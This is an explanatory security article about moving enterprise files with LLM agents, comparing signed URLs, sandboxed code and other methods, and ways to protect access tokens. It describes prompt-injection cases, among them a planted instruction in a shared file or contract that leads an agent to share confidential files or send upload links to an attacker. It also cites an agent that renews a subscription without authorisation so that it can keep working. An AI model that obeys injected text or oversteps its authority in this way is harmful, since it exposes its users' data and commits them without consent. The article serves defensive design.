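# Risks of giving an LLM agent shell and external network access when moving enterprise files

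## What happens when an AI agent moves a file

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions, step by step, to complete a task that someone has set. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Companies connect agents to their document stores to find, summarise, edit and file documents. Editing is harder than summarising, which only requires a document's text. A PDF or Word file is binary data, which a language model handles badly, so the agent often has to use other software to edit it. The storage service issues a temporary link, and the agent runs a command that downloads the file to a machine with that software.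 This takes a command line, a network connection and a secret that proves permission. Any of these can be misused by an attacker or by an agent that makes a mistake.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to take 500 contracts of about 2 MB each from the company's cloud storage, add a cover page to each one naming the parties, and save the results in a deal folder. About a gigabyte of documents leaves storage, and slightly more goes back in.

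### One contract, from request to deal folder

The analyst types the request into a harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine that runs its commands. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a harness does not isolate anything by itself; isolation has to come from the machine and the controls around it. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. These must fit in the context window, the text the model can read at one time, and the tools' later output goes into the same window.

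Writing about AI agents often uses "token" for two unrelated things, so it helps to distinguish them. "Model tokens" are the small units of text that a model processes, and "access tokens" are strings that prove permission to use a service.

The model can access a storage account only by writing a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness sends the call to an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the protocol as an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, and it has since spread widely. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, though this doesn't measure the number of users. In the example, the server belongs to the storage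 service and acts with the analyst's permissions. It lists the folder and returns 500 names and file numbers, which the harness places in the context window.

If the analyst had only wanted the contracts moved, the job could end about here. Box is a cloud storage company whose MCP server closely fits this example, and its *Available tools* lists one tool that moves a file to another folder and one that copies it. Both act inside the storage service, so the contents never leave it. But none of the listed tools can insert a cover page into an existing contract, so a program outside the service has to do that.

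Sending the contract through the model is a poor option. The server would have to encode the binary file as text, which adds about a third to its size. A 2 MB contract would become roughly 2.7 million characters, which the model would have to read and reproduce without error. Of the several alternatives, the relevant one here is the signed URL, a temporary web address that itself grants permission to download or upload a particular file.

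Cerenza and Krivanka, in *Challenges in delivering unstructured content efficiently over MCP*, the slides for a Box talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026), print the messages for one download and one upload. For a single contract the sequence goes like this:

1. The model calls a tool that requests a download link. The server returns a web address and an expiry of 900, presumably seconds, which would be fifteen minutes. Both enter the context window.
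2. The model writes a command for curl, a standard program for transferring data to and from web addresses. The harness runs the command in a shell, a command interpreter through which the agent can run programs on a machine. The machine opens an outbound connection to the storage service and saves the contract to its disk. The printed command contains no password or login, so the address alone is enough.
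3. The agent extracts some text from the contract to find out who the parties are. That text enters the context window. A PDF program then adds the cover page.
4. The model calls a second tool and gets back an upload address, a session identifier, an access token for the upload and another expiry of 900.
5. The model writes a second curl command, with the access token in it, and the shell sends the finished file to the deal folder.

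The contract's binary contents have stayed out of the model's context window, as intended, but the secret access token has entered it. The model reads the token in a tool result and copies it into a command, where it is labeled "Bearer", the standard term for an access token that works for whoever holds it.

Box issues each link for a single use, so moving 500 contracts takes 1,000 link requests, in addition to the shell commands. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It uses "should" for both, whereas the specification uses "must" for firm requirements. An analyst is unlikely to read a thousand prompts carefully, and grouping them into one approval removes most of the protection.

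### The risk as Box states it

Box's *Overcoming your MCP file, security, and access challenges* (2026) lists signed URLs as one of four ways to deliver content. Box warns that they require the agent to have shell and external network access, which opens broader avenues of attack and may expose access tokens. It calls the method "riskier" and reserves it for "high-trust environments", a term that Box does not define and that has no standard definition.

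Box sells this product and has little reason to invent a weakness in it, so its warning is fairly easy to believe, although it doesn't quantify how much riskier the method is. Its reassurances need more checking. A follow-up post, Box's *Upload and download binary with MCP*, presents the finished feature without repeating the warning about the shell. It emphasizes the link's short expiry, its tie to the user's login session, the audit log and the need for an administrator to switch the feature on. These safeguards all govern the link, not what else the agent might do with a command line and a network connection.

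Most of the added risk seems to lie there. Box's sharing tools are off by default, and if an administrator leaves them off, the MCP server will not share a file with an outsider. But an agent with a shell can post the downloaded copy to any web server its machine can reach, and the MCP server will have no record of it. OpenAI, which also sells agents, says in its guide that a shell combined with unrestricted outbound connections can bypass higher-level controls.

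### What the agent can reach, and what harm remains

A system's attack surface is the set of points where someone could get into it or get something out of it. An agent's attack surface is hard to list because the agent chooses how to use its tools. OpenAI offers three measures that make this manageable. The reachable surface covers the files and systems the agent can get into, what it can do there, and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The maximum completed effect is the worst outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

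The analyst's task involves 500 contracts, but the agent can usually reach much more. It has access to the machine where the shell runs and, unless someone has narrowed its access, to every file her account can open. If the machine is her own laptop, a job about cover pages also puts her saved passwords and unrelated documents within the agent's reach. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents installed on people's own computers run with the full privileges of the user who launches them, and that no internal barriers keep a fault in one part of the program from affecting the others. The harness can also have flaws. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about the source code of a single agent program, OpenClaw.

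Two setups for this job can use the same model and the same signed URLs but differ in what the agent can reach. In the first, the agent has the analyst's whole account and its machine can connect anywhere. The blast radius is everything she can read, sent to anyone, and the maximum completed effect is the same, because one command can finish the transfer with no second decision. In the second, the agent can open only the folder of contracts, and its machine can connect only to the storage service. The agent might still ruin 500 copies or save them where the wrong people can see them. But the company keeps its originals if the agent has no permission to overwrite them, and the agent can't open the analyst's other files.

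Human approval only partly limits the damage an agent can do. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies, where approving the outgoing message does not undo the sensitive read or close other permitted paths. Likewise, requiring approval before the final upload of the contracts does nothing about a copy already sent elsewhere during the download.

### Where the harm comes from

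An outsider can plant text or software that the agent will pick up, such as a sentence hidden in a contract. An agent that needs a program to add cover pages may well install one, and it may also load "skills", which are packaged add-ons from public marketplaces. Zhang and colleagues cite a count of more than 300 malicious skills on these marketplaces.

An insider can misuse the agent. An employee with permission to open the contracts one at a time can have an agent copy all of them in an afternoon, using an instruction that looks like ordinary work. A colleague can also plant text in a shared file, as an outsider would.

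The agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor may be approved and the amount within limits, so every component permits the payment, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. In the file example, an upload link might expire halfway through the batch, and the agent might look for somewhere else to put the files.

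NIST's notice divides the risks similarly but leaves out insiders, because it covers only risks that arise from the model: hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models that do harm anyway. Long-established security practice helps considerably with the other risks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among NIST's respondents that cybersecurity fundamentals still apply to agents but need adapting.

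### The lethal trifecta

The part that needs the most adapting is prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection works because, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the analyst's request, the harness's instructions and the words of a contract all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source. It may ignore a planted instruction on one run and obey it on the next. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is the victim, from jailbreaking, where the user tries to get a model to say something embarrassing.

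Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a set of three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data it names and send that data out. Willison lists cases in Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitLab's Duo chatbot and GitHub's MCP server, among many others. GitHub's server alone provided all three capabilities, since it could read public issues filed by anyone, access private code repositories and publish changes containing the private material. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the cases he lists, usually by blocking the outward path. They cannot do that for a customer who combines these capabilities from separate tools, which he says MCP encourages.

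Box acknowledges that its server has all three conditions "by design", and it describes an attack that needs no shell. Bob shares a harmless file with Alice and later edits it to include hidden instructions. When Alice asks her agent for a financial projection, the agent finds Bob's file in its search, produces the projection, and also shares her confidential files with Bob. Box says this is not a hypothetical edge case, but it names no incident.

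The 500 contracts meet Willison's conditions without any stretching:

- **Private data.** The contracts are confidential, and so, probably, is much of what else the analyst's account can open.
- **Untrusted content.** Cerenza and Krivanka count any file that another user created or updated as untrusted input. Lawyers for the other side will have drafted many of these contracts, and the agent has to read part of each one to write its cover page. One bad file in 500 is enough.
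- **A way out.** The shell and its outbound connection provide one. The deal folder may provide another, because Cerenza and Krivanka also count uploading to a shared location as external communication, and deal folders often have members from outside the company.

Signed URLs require an outbound connection, so a company that uses them can restrict outbound access but cannot block it entirely. The shell also makes an attack easier. Bob needed an account on the storage service and an agent with permission to share files, but if the agent has a shell and unrestricted outbound access, he needs only a sentence in a contract and his own web server.

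The trifecta is a test for data theft, and a deployment that passes it can still damage files without sending anything out. For example, a planted instruction could change a payment date in one contract, or an agent could put the wrong party's name on 40 cover pages.

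## Choosing how the file's contents travel

The analyst's agent needs a shell and egress (outbound network connections from the machine where its commands run) because the storage service gives it a link and the agent has to fetch the file itself. There are at least five other ways to get a contract to whatever has to read or change it, and most of them need neither. The methods differ mainly in which software copies the file's bytes: the model, the harness, a program in an isolated environment, a shell command or the storage service.

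### A text version of the document

An agent that only has to read a contract doesn't need a copy of the file. The model calls a tool with the file's number, the storage service extracts the text on its own machines, and the harness places that text in the context window. Box recommends Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with ordinary characters, and suggests page images where the layout matters. Cerenza and Krivanka show an invoice converted to Markdown that keeps its line items and totals in a table.

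Text versions are also small. A forty-page contract at 500 words a page is about 20,000 words, or roughly 120,000 characters. That is less than a twentieth of the 2.7 million needed to encode the 2 MB file.

The drawback is that the conversion can't be reversed. It discards fonts, page breaks and signatures, so a program can't rebuild the original PDF from the text, and Box warns that the agent can't save changes back. This matters a lot for a signed contract, because a file rebuilt from extracted text would not be the document the parties signed.

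### The whole file, encoded as text

Base64 encodes binary data using 64 ordinary characters. Each character carries six bits, so three bytes (24 bits) become four characters, making the text a third larger than the file. A 75 KB file becomes about 100 KB of text, and a 20 MB file becomes about 26.7 million characters.

In Box's description of an edit, the agent calls a download tool, and the server returns the file as a base64 string. The agent decodes the string, makes the change, encodes the result and passes the new string to an upload tool. The server then decodes it and saves the file.

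Most of the trouble is in the middle of that sequence. A model can't add a page to a PDF by reading base64, so it needs an editing program, and it can only pass the file to that program by writing the string out again. In the worst case the string enters the context window four times: as the download result, as the input to the editing program, as that program's output, and as the input to the upload tool. The model has to write both inputs character by character. Cerenza and Krivanka call this a lack of composability, since one tool's output can't go straight into the next tool.

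Base64-encoded files fill the context window quickly. A common rule of thumb for English is four characters per model token, and base64 probably averages fewer. Even at four, each copy of a 2 MB contract takes about 670,000 model tokens, and each copy of a 20 MB file takes 6.7 million, several times the capacity of a one-million-token window. Box adds that the encoded data weakens the model's attention to everything else in the window, and that many harnesses cap the size of a tool call.

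The model may also change the data as it copies. If it gets one character in a million wrong, a 2 MB contract, which is about 2.67 million characters when encoded as text, has about a 7% chance of surviving one copy intact (0.999999 raised to the power of 2.67 million). Only about 35 of the 500 contracts would come through undamaged. The error rate is invented, but the calculation shows why accuracy that would be excellent for prose is not good enough for copying these files. Word files are compressed archives and PDFs usually contain compressed sections, so one wrong character can spoil a page or stop the file from opening. The damage can also go unnoticed until someone needs the file.

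Box tested base64 against its own signed URLs in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. With base64, a 175 KB file was corrupted in the upload and a 20 MB upload failed entirely, while the signed URL completed the transfer in about 30 seconds. Box was comparing a feature it was launching with a method it had already rejected. In its written account, Box doesn't say which model it used, how often it repeated each transfer, what stopped the 20 MB upload, or whether the 30 seconds refers to the 20 MB file, and it gives no results for the other alternatives.

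The general finding is still easy to believe, since arithmetic rules out the 20 MB transfer. The 175 KB result is more informative because an overflowing context window probably doesn't explain the corruption. At four characters per model token, that file is about 58,000 tokens long, which many context windows could hold. Copying errors can also corrupt smaller files, though less often, so 175 KB isn't a safe limit.

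Base64 is harmless when ordinary software does the copying. Langdock, whose platform connects models to MCP tools, has the model write only a file's name or storage path. Before the MCP server receives the call, Langdock's software replaces that reference with the encoded contents, which are still a third larger than the original file.

### Links that the harness fetches

MCP has its own mechanism for this, called resources. A resource is data that the server makes available at an address for the harness to read. In Cerenza and Krivanka's example, the model calls a download tool and gets back a resource link containing an address, a file name and a file type. The harness then sends that address to the server in a second request, `resources/read`, and the server returns the file's contents in base64.

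The harness can then display the file, save it or put it into the context window, though the last option would bring back the problems of the previous method. This method doesn't use a shell, and the contents travel over the harness's existing connection to the MCP server.

Resources work well for images, which the harness can display directly, but they're a poor fit for the contracts. Box says most MCP clients (the parts of harnesses that talk to MCP servers) don't fetch resources automatically and need the user to select them, so the analyst could end up choosing 500 files by hand. Size limits also apply. The protocol doesn't let clients upload their own resources, so the agent couldn't return the edited contracts as resources.

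### A program in a sandbox with no egress

The model can write a program that calls tools, instead of calling them one at a time. Box calls this "Code Mode". The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations it can reach. Box says its sandbox has no outbound network access.

A program with no network connection can't contact the storage service, so its tool calls have to leave through a bridge, a piece of software outside the sandbox that passes on approved calls. The contracts would travel like this:

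1. The model writes a program that loops over the 500 file numbers, and the harness starts it in the sandbox.
2. The program calls a download function. The bridge takes the file number, adds the credentials and calls the MCP server.
3. The contract comes back through the bridge into the sandbox.
4. A PDF library adds the cover page.
5. The program calls an upload function, and the bridge sends the finished file to the deal folder.
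6. The program prints a short result, such as the number of files saved, and only that enters the context window.

The party names can come from text versions that the agent read beforehand. The credentials stay outside the sandbox, so neither the model nor its code has them. If a planted sentence causes the model to write code that posts a contract to an outside web server, the connection fails.

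Even then, data can still leave, because the code can call any tool the bridge offers. If one of those tools shares files with outsiders, the code can use it to share a contract. Box counts every operation that changes something, even renaming a folder, as a possible route for exfiltration (moving data to a place its owner didn't authorise). A new folder name can carry a few words from a confidential document to anyone who can see the folder.

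Code mode should also be faster for a large batch. If all 1,000 signed-URL transfers took Box's 30 seconds and ran one after another, they would take more than eight hours. The model probably spends much of each 30 seconds requesting a link and writing a command, since 20 MB in 30 seconds would be slow for an office connection. A loop in code mode avoids those steps.

The main limit is that some environments don't support a sandboxed code mode. Box offers signed URLs for these environments, which suggests that many customers don't have one. The sandbox must also include the PDF library from the start, because the program can't download it. How well a sandbox confines code is a separate question, which comes up again with the choice of shell.

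### A signed URL and a shell command

Signed URLs require much less of the harness, which needs only a way to run curl. The storage service needs a tool that issues links. Box's version, which uses two links for each edited contract, is one of several. FutureSearch's *How to Upload Large Files to an MCP Server* describes another, built by a company that sells AI research agents.

FutureSearch's upload tool takes a file name and returns a complete curl command and a link that works for five minutes. The agent runs the command, which sends the file from the sandbox's disk to FutureSearch's server. The server checks the link's signature and the file's size and type, and accepts each link only once. It then returns a 36-character identifier that the agent can give to other tools. A spreadsheet with 10,000 rows therefore adds only the link, the command and the identifier to the context window.

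According to FutureSearch, the most common failure is that the agent gets a valid link but can't use it. The sandbox in Anthropic's apps blocks outbound requests by default, so curl returns a network error until the user adds FutureSearch's domain to the allowlist. Using a signed URL therefore requires access to only one domain, not the whole internet. Links can also expire before the agent uses them, and the server rejects files over 50 MB, though that limit is ample for a 2 MB contract.

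As with Box's version, the link passes through the context window and could leak from there.

FutureSearch supports two other routes that avoid curl. When its MCP server runs on the user's computer, the server can read the file directly from disk, which requires access to that disk. The server can also fetch data from a public web address, in which case it makes the outbound connection itself. An attacker could supply an address inside the server's own network and use the server to probe that network, so FutureSearch checks and restricts the addresses.

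### A transfer between storage services

If nobody needs to open the file, it doesn't have to pass through the agent's machine. Box's tools for moving and copying files work this way within Box. A managed transfer system can do the same between separate services. Globus, which research institutions use to move large datasets between their storage systems, is a well-developed example.

*Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that runs scientific jobs on several supercomputers and moves the data through Globus. The agent calls `move_data` with references to a source and a destination. The underlying software, Diamond, matches each reference to a storage location that the user has permission to use, submits the transfer to Globus and returns a handle that identifies the transfer. Globus then moves the data directly between the two storage systems. A separate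 service monitors the transfer and notifies the agent when it finishes or fails.

The agent works with only the references, the handle and a short status message. Xie and colleagues say that the agent "is not in the data path", and that Globus access tokens and login keys stay in the system's authorisation component, so the model never receives them.

The experiments support the convenience of this design more than its safety. Most of them measure how quickly the system places computing jobs on four supercomputers. In two trials, coding agents went inactive for 37 and 84 minutes while a remote job ran. They never asked for its status and resumed when it finished, which is evidence that an agent can hold a handle and wait. The experiments didn't measure transfer speed. They also didn't test the system against attacks, so the case for its safety rests on the design.

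A managed transfer also doesn't edit the file. Diamond can run a program on the receiving machine, and that program could add a cover page, but Xie and colleagues note that the system does not sandbox users' code, so the risk of running the wrong program moves to that machine. Even without a shell, an agent that may name any destination can still send a file to the wrong one.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) reports that the July revision of the protocol removed sessions, which servers used to keep state between a client's calls. Servers that need to keep state now issue handles, which the client passes back as ordinary tool arguments. A handle is fairly safe in the context window if the server checks on every call that the user is allowed to use it. Without that check, anyone who has the handle can use it, as with a bearer token.

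Some companies sell a middle option. Merge's *File transfers* describes a service that temporarily stores a file of up to 100 MB and gives the tool a reference to it. The file's contents bypass the model, but another company's system holds them during that time.

### The six methods compared

In this table, egress means connections from the machine that runs the agent's commands. The harness's own connection to the MCP server doesn't count.

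| Method | Can it edit binary files? | Does it need a shell? | Does it need egress? | Does a credential enter the context window? | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text version | No | No | No | No | Loses layout; changes can't go back into the original |
| Base64 through the model | Small files at best, with a separate editing program | Not for the transfer | No | No | Size, speed and silent corruption |
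| MCP resource | No, because it has no upload | No | No | No | Users often select files by hand; size limits |
| Code in a sandbox without egress | Yes | No, but it needs somewhere to run code | No | No | The harness must support it; software must be installed in advance |
| Signed URL with curl | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the storage service | Yes, the link and sometimes an access token | Links expire; each transfer needs a new one |
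| Managed transfer | No, unless a program runs at the destination | No | No | No, if the handle is useless to other people | Both storage services must support it |

A signed URL is the only method here that needs a shell and external network access and also exposes a credential to the model. The harness could avoid all of this by fetching the file itself and never showing the model the link, and MCP's maintainers are drafting a standard way to do that.

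### Where the MCP standard stands

The Model Context Protocol's File Uploads Working Group dates from April 2026. Its *File Uploads Charter* describes the problem the group set out to solve: servers that need a file from a user have to ask in prose for a base64 string or a local path. The group started from Specification Enhancement Proposal 2356 (SEP-2356), which would let a tool declare that one of its inputs is a file, so that the harness can show a file picker and supply the contents. The charter listed SEP-2356 as a draft, with a target date of the end of May. The group has since added downloads as a secondary goal. In late November, SEP-2356 was not among the accepted or final proposals in the protocol's index.

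The group's more recent work goes further than a file picker. On 10 November 2026 Model Context Protocol published a draft extension covering both uploads and downloads. An upload would go as follows:

1. The server marks one of a tool's inputs as a file. The model calls the tool, and the harness gets the user's approval or applies a policy that the company has set.
2. The harness sends only the file's details, such as its name, type and size. The server checks permissions and storage space before any contents move.
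3. The server replies with an upload link and a value representing the unfinished job.
4. The harness uploads the file and repeats the tool call with that value attached.
5. The server confirms that the file has arrived, checks its size and type, and runs the tool.

The model makes one call and sees one result. Neither the link nor the file's contents enter the context window, and the transfer needs no shell. For downloads, the harness receives the link separately from the text meant for the model, fetches the file, and checks its size and, if the server supplied one, its hash. A matching hash shows only that the bytes are the ones the server described, so the harness still has to treat the file as untrusted.

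This would remove much of the risk in Box's current method, but the upload's destination remains a weak point. The harness asks for approval before it knows where the upload will go, so a malicious server could approve the request and then supply a link to a machine it controls. The draft recommends that harnesses keep a list of permitted destinations, but whether to require one is still an open question.

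Nobody can rely on the extension yet, because it's experimental and optional, and it had no reference implementation when the group announced it. The group expected to finalise it before the end of 2026, but each harness and storage service would still have to adopt it. A separate Filesystems Working Group plans to let clients create, update and delete resources, which would add the upload support described earlier as missing, but the proposals it has taken on are also still open.

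### Which method suits the 500 contracts

A company should use a shell with outbound network access only when no other method can do the job. Whether another method can do it depends on what the analyst wants to do with the contracts.

If she only wants to know who the parties are, text versions are enough. The 500 contracts are roughly 30,000 model tokens each, or about 15 million in total, so the harness would have to process them in batches, each with a fresh context window. Scanned contracts may need page images instead. Box's two signed-URL tools, `get_download_url` and `get_upload_url`, can stay off.

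Copying the contracts unchanged is easier still. Within Box, the agent sends the ID numbers of the files and the deal folder, and Box makes the copies. If the deal folder is on a different service, a managed transfer is the best choice where both services support one. Otherwise, the contents have to pass through a machine that can reach both services. An ordinary script could do the copying there, without the agent.

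Adding the cover pages requires a program that can change a PDF. Code mode should be the first choice if the harness supports it. If it doesn't, the company should consider how varied the edits are. All 500 contracts need the same change, so a developer could write a small tool that takes a file number and two party names, adds the page and saves a new copy. The agent would call that tool and wouldn't need a shell. Writing the tool is probably too much work for a single batch of twenty contracts, but it seems worthwhile for a job that recurs every month.

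Signed URLs make the most sense when the edits vary too much for a fixed tool and the harness has no code mode. Even then, the agent needs the shell for only part of the job. One run can read the text versions and list the file numbers and party names without it. A second run can then make the changes, using the shell and a connection only to the storage service.

The company also has to make sure the agent uses only the method the company chose. Box offers a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that switches between the MCP server, Box's command-line program and direct requests to Box's systems, depending on what is available. This helps the agent finish a job, but if the company chose a method because it avoids the shell, it needs to disable the alternatives. Otherwise, the agent may switch to the shell when a tool call fails.

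## Protecting the token that authorises a transfer

When a company uses signed URLs, the agent handles working secrets. For each contract it edits, a download address and an upload token pass through its context window, and anyone who copies one before it expires can use it. The company can make each secret less useful to a thief or keep it away from the model altogether.

### Where the upload token goes

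In the upload command that Cerenza and Krivanka print, the session identifier goes into the web address, and the upload token goes into an authorisation header, a line of the request that proves permission. On the way, several systems may copy the token:

| Place | How the token gets there | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The MCP server returns the token to the harness | As long as the harness keeps its logs |
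| Context window | The harness adds the result, and the model repeats the token in its command | Until the session ends or the harness trims the window |
| Model provider | The harness sends the context window with each later request to the model | Depends on the provider's terms |
| Saved transcript | The harness stores the conversation so that the user can return to it | Until someone deletes it |
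| Process list | The operating system lists running commands with their arguments | While curl runs |
| Shell history | An interactive shell records each command; a shell that runs a single command usually doesn't | Until newer entries replace it |
| Proxy log | A company proxy that decrypts traffic may record the request | As long as the company keeps its logs |
| Error message | A failed command, or curl in its verbose mode, may print the request | As long as the transcript or error report |

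Each token appears once in a tool result and again in a command, so 500 downloads and 500 uploads leave at least 2,000 copies in one transcript. Most of these copies remain after the token expires, and a month-old transcript is harmless if every token in it expired after fifteen minutes. A copy is dangerous if an attacker can read it while the token still works. On a default Linux machine, any account can read the process list, including any token passed as a command argument. The context window is also exposed, because a planted instruction can make the agent send a token elsewhere as soon as it arrives.

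A long-lived key is much worse to leak than a short-lived one. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how a key that a user pastes into a chat can spread to conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, code it writes and error reports. Software keeps these records so people and programs can retrieve them later, and the key may still work when they do.

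The token's position in the request also affects how likely it is to be logged. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) explains that software commonly logs web addresses but less often logs headers. Box's upload token, which travels in a header, is therefore less likely to reach a proxy log than its download address, which needs no header. AWS recommends removing signatures from logged addresses, and Amazon's storage service does so in its own logs. AWS's search pattern looks for the label Amazon puts before a signature, so a company that uses Box needs its own pattern.

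Some copies of the token are easy to avoid. For example, curl can read a header from a file, which keeps the token out of the process list. But if the model has to write that file, the token is still in the context window.

### Anyone who holds a bearer token can use it

OAuth is a widely used standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf at another service. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define a bearer token as one that gives every holder the same ability to use it, without requiring proof that they control a cryptographic key. If a thief copies the agent's upload token, the storage service cannot distinguish the thief from the agent from the token alone.

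Signed URLs work the same way, and AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes Amazon's version as a bearer token. FutureSearch puts an upload identifier, an expiry time and a signature in each link. Its server computes the signature using HMAC-SHA256, which combines the link's details with a secret key. If a thief changes the expiry time, the signature no longer matches and the server refuses the link, but the thief can still use the link exactly as issued.

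Jones and Hardt require every request that carries a bearer token to use an encrypted connection, and the client to check the server's certificate. This protects the token in transit, but not in a transcript at either end. They also advise against putting bearer tokens in page URLs, because browsers and web servers may store those URLs insecurely. A signed URL carries the same risk because the URL itself is the credential, but almost any program can use one, including curl.

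### Four separate limits

Box describes its links as short-lived, single-use and bound to the user's OAuth session. These three properties are separate from one another and from how much each link gives access to.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token works. Jones and Hardt recommend an hour or less, and AWS considers 60 seconds practical under good conditions. Tokens found in old logs will then have expired, but a short lifetime does little against an automated attack, which may need only a few seconds. AWS checks the expiry only when a request begins, so a large download that starts just before the deadline can finish after it.

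A single-use link is useless to a thief who finds it in a log after it has been used, but it doesn't protect the file if the thief uses it first. Suppose one contract contains a hidden instruction to post each new link to an outside web server. The agent requests a link at 10:00:00 and posts it, the thief downloads the file at 10:00:03, and the agent's own download fails at 10:00:05. The agent will probably just request another link, so the harness or storage service should alert someone when a download fails because the link has already been used.

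If the agent requests all 500 links at the start, most of them sit unused for minutes. Requesting each link immediately before its transfer gives a thief much less time to steal and use it.

A narrow scope limits which files a token can reach and what its holder can do with them. Someone who steals a download link for one contract gets only that contract. A stolen upload token may let the thief put a false document in the deal folder, even if it doesn't let them read anything. The scope should also include the intended service, which OAuth calls the audience, so that other services won't accept the token. Cerenza and Krivanka don't say whether Box's upload token works only at the upload address, so a company should ask Box before relying on the token's scope.

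Binding a token to a client is the only one of the four limits that can make a stolen, unused token useless. The client holds a private key that never leaves its machine, and the service links the token to the matching public key. Whenever the client uses the token, it must prove that it holds the private key, which a thief who has only the token can't do. Two extensions to OAuth, DPoP and mutual TLS, work this way.

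Binding the token helps against copies that leave the machine. But when the agent has a shell, an attacker who controls the agent through planted text doesn't have to steal the token, because the agent can make the request from the right machine with the right key.

Box presents its session binding as a way to attribute each transfer to a user and an application in the audit log. The binding doesn't appear to restrict who can use a link, since Box describes no such check and the printed download command includes no login or key. Unless Box confirms that it checks who is using a link, a company should assume that anyone who obtains an unused link can use it.

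### How other storage services limit their links

In Amazon S3, a cloud storage service, a signed URL is called a "presigned URL" and permits one action, such as a download or an upload, on one stored file. It works repeatedly until it expires, which can be up to seven days after a program creates it. AWS says that single use is not a feature. It has published a way to put tokens that can be exchanged only once in front of short-lived links, but customers have to set it up themselves.

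Customers can also restrict S3 links with storage policies. One policy can block signatures more than ten minutes old, whatever expiry the link contains, and another can allow requests only from the company's network. The network rule is a coarse form of client binding, since every machine on the permitted network passes. Upload links need particular care because S3 replaces any existing file of the same name. A stolen link could overwrite a finished contract unless the company keeps earlier versions.

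Microsoft's equivalent for Azure Storage is the shared access signature, or SAS. Microsoft's *Discover shared access signatures* explains that the link includes start and end times and letters for its permissions, such as "r" for read, "w" for write and "d" for delete. A SAS can cover a whole container of files, which may hold much more than one contract. Microsoft recommends the "user delegation" type, which relies on a user's Microsoft login credentials instead of the storage account's master key. This type can last at most seven days, according to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob with PowerShell*.

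Anyone who obtains an ordinary SAS can use it. Microsoft has a newer version in public preview that names one permitted user. Petri's *User-Bound User Delegation SAS in Azure Storage* quotes Microsoft's explanation that this user must also log in before the link works. This binds the SAS to its client, so a thief who had copied only the link could not use it. The binding would not help if the agent's machine also held the user's login.

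Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to OneDrive and SharePoint, handles large files through an upload session. According to Microsoft, the program sends its access token once, to open the session, and receives an upload address. It then sends the file to that address in pieces, without the access token. Including the token with a piece can cause that request to fail.

An upload session can't be single-use in the ordinary sense, because every piece of the file goes to the same address. Each piece also extends the expiry time, so the original expiry isn't a firm deadline. Anyone with the address can also cancel the session. Microsoft lets a program wait to create the final file until it sends a separate request, but for business accounts that request goes to the same address, so the extra step adds no protection if the address is stolen.

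monday.com, which sells project-management software, separates these powers better. In monday.com's *Get Asset Upload URL (Platform MCP)*, the agent uploads the file to a signed URL and then calls another MCP tool to attach it to a project item. A thief with only the upload link can't complete that last step.

| Link | Life | Use | Scope | Check on who presents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box signed URL | 900, presumably seconds, in the printed example | Once | One file | None described |
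| S3 presigned URL | Up to 7 days | Repeated | One action on one file | Optional network restriction |
| Azure user delegation SAS | Up to 7 days | Repeated | One file or a whole container, with chosen permissions | Login, in the user-bound preview |
| Graph upload session | Extends with each piece | Repeated until the upload finishes | One destination file | None once the session is open |

Of the four, Box has the strictest default limits on reuse. But S3 lets a company add a network restriction, which Box doesn't mention for its links, so a carefully configured S3 link could be safer if someone steals it before its first use.

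The services also differ in how a company can withdraw a leaked link. For S3, the company has to disable the credentials that signed the link or remove their permissions. Either step can break other links and jobs that depend on those credentials, which is a good reason to sign an agent's links with an identity that nothing else uses.

### A rough measure of exposure

Multiplying the number of files a token can reach by the hours it stays valid gives its exposure in file-hours, a simple measure for comparing setups. For 500 one-file links that each last 900 seconds (0.25 hours), the total exposure is 500 × 0.25 = 125 file-hours. If the links are single-use and the agent uses each one after 30 seconds, the total falls to 500 × 30/3,600, or about 4.2 file-hours.

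A one-hour access token for an account with 50,000 files has an exposure of 50,000 file-hours. That is 400 times the figure for unused links and about 12,000 times that for links the agent uses quickly. This difference is the main argument for one-file links.

One-file links can create more exposure than a token for the whole account if their expiry is set carelessly. For example, 500 S3 download links with the maximum life of seven days (168 hours) have an exposure of 500 × 168 = 84,000 file-hours, which is more than that of the one-hour account token.

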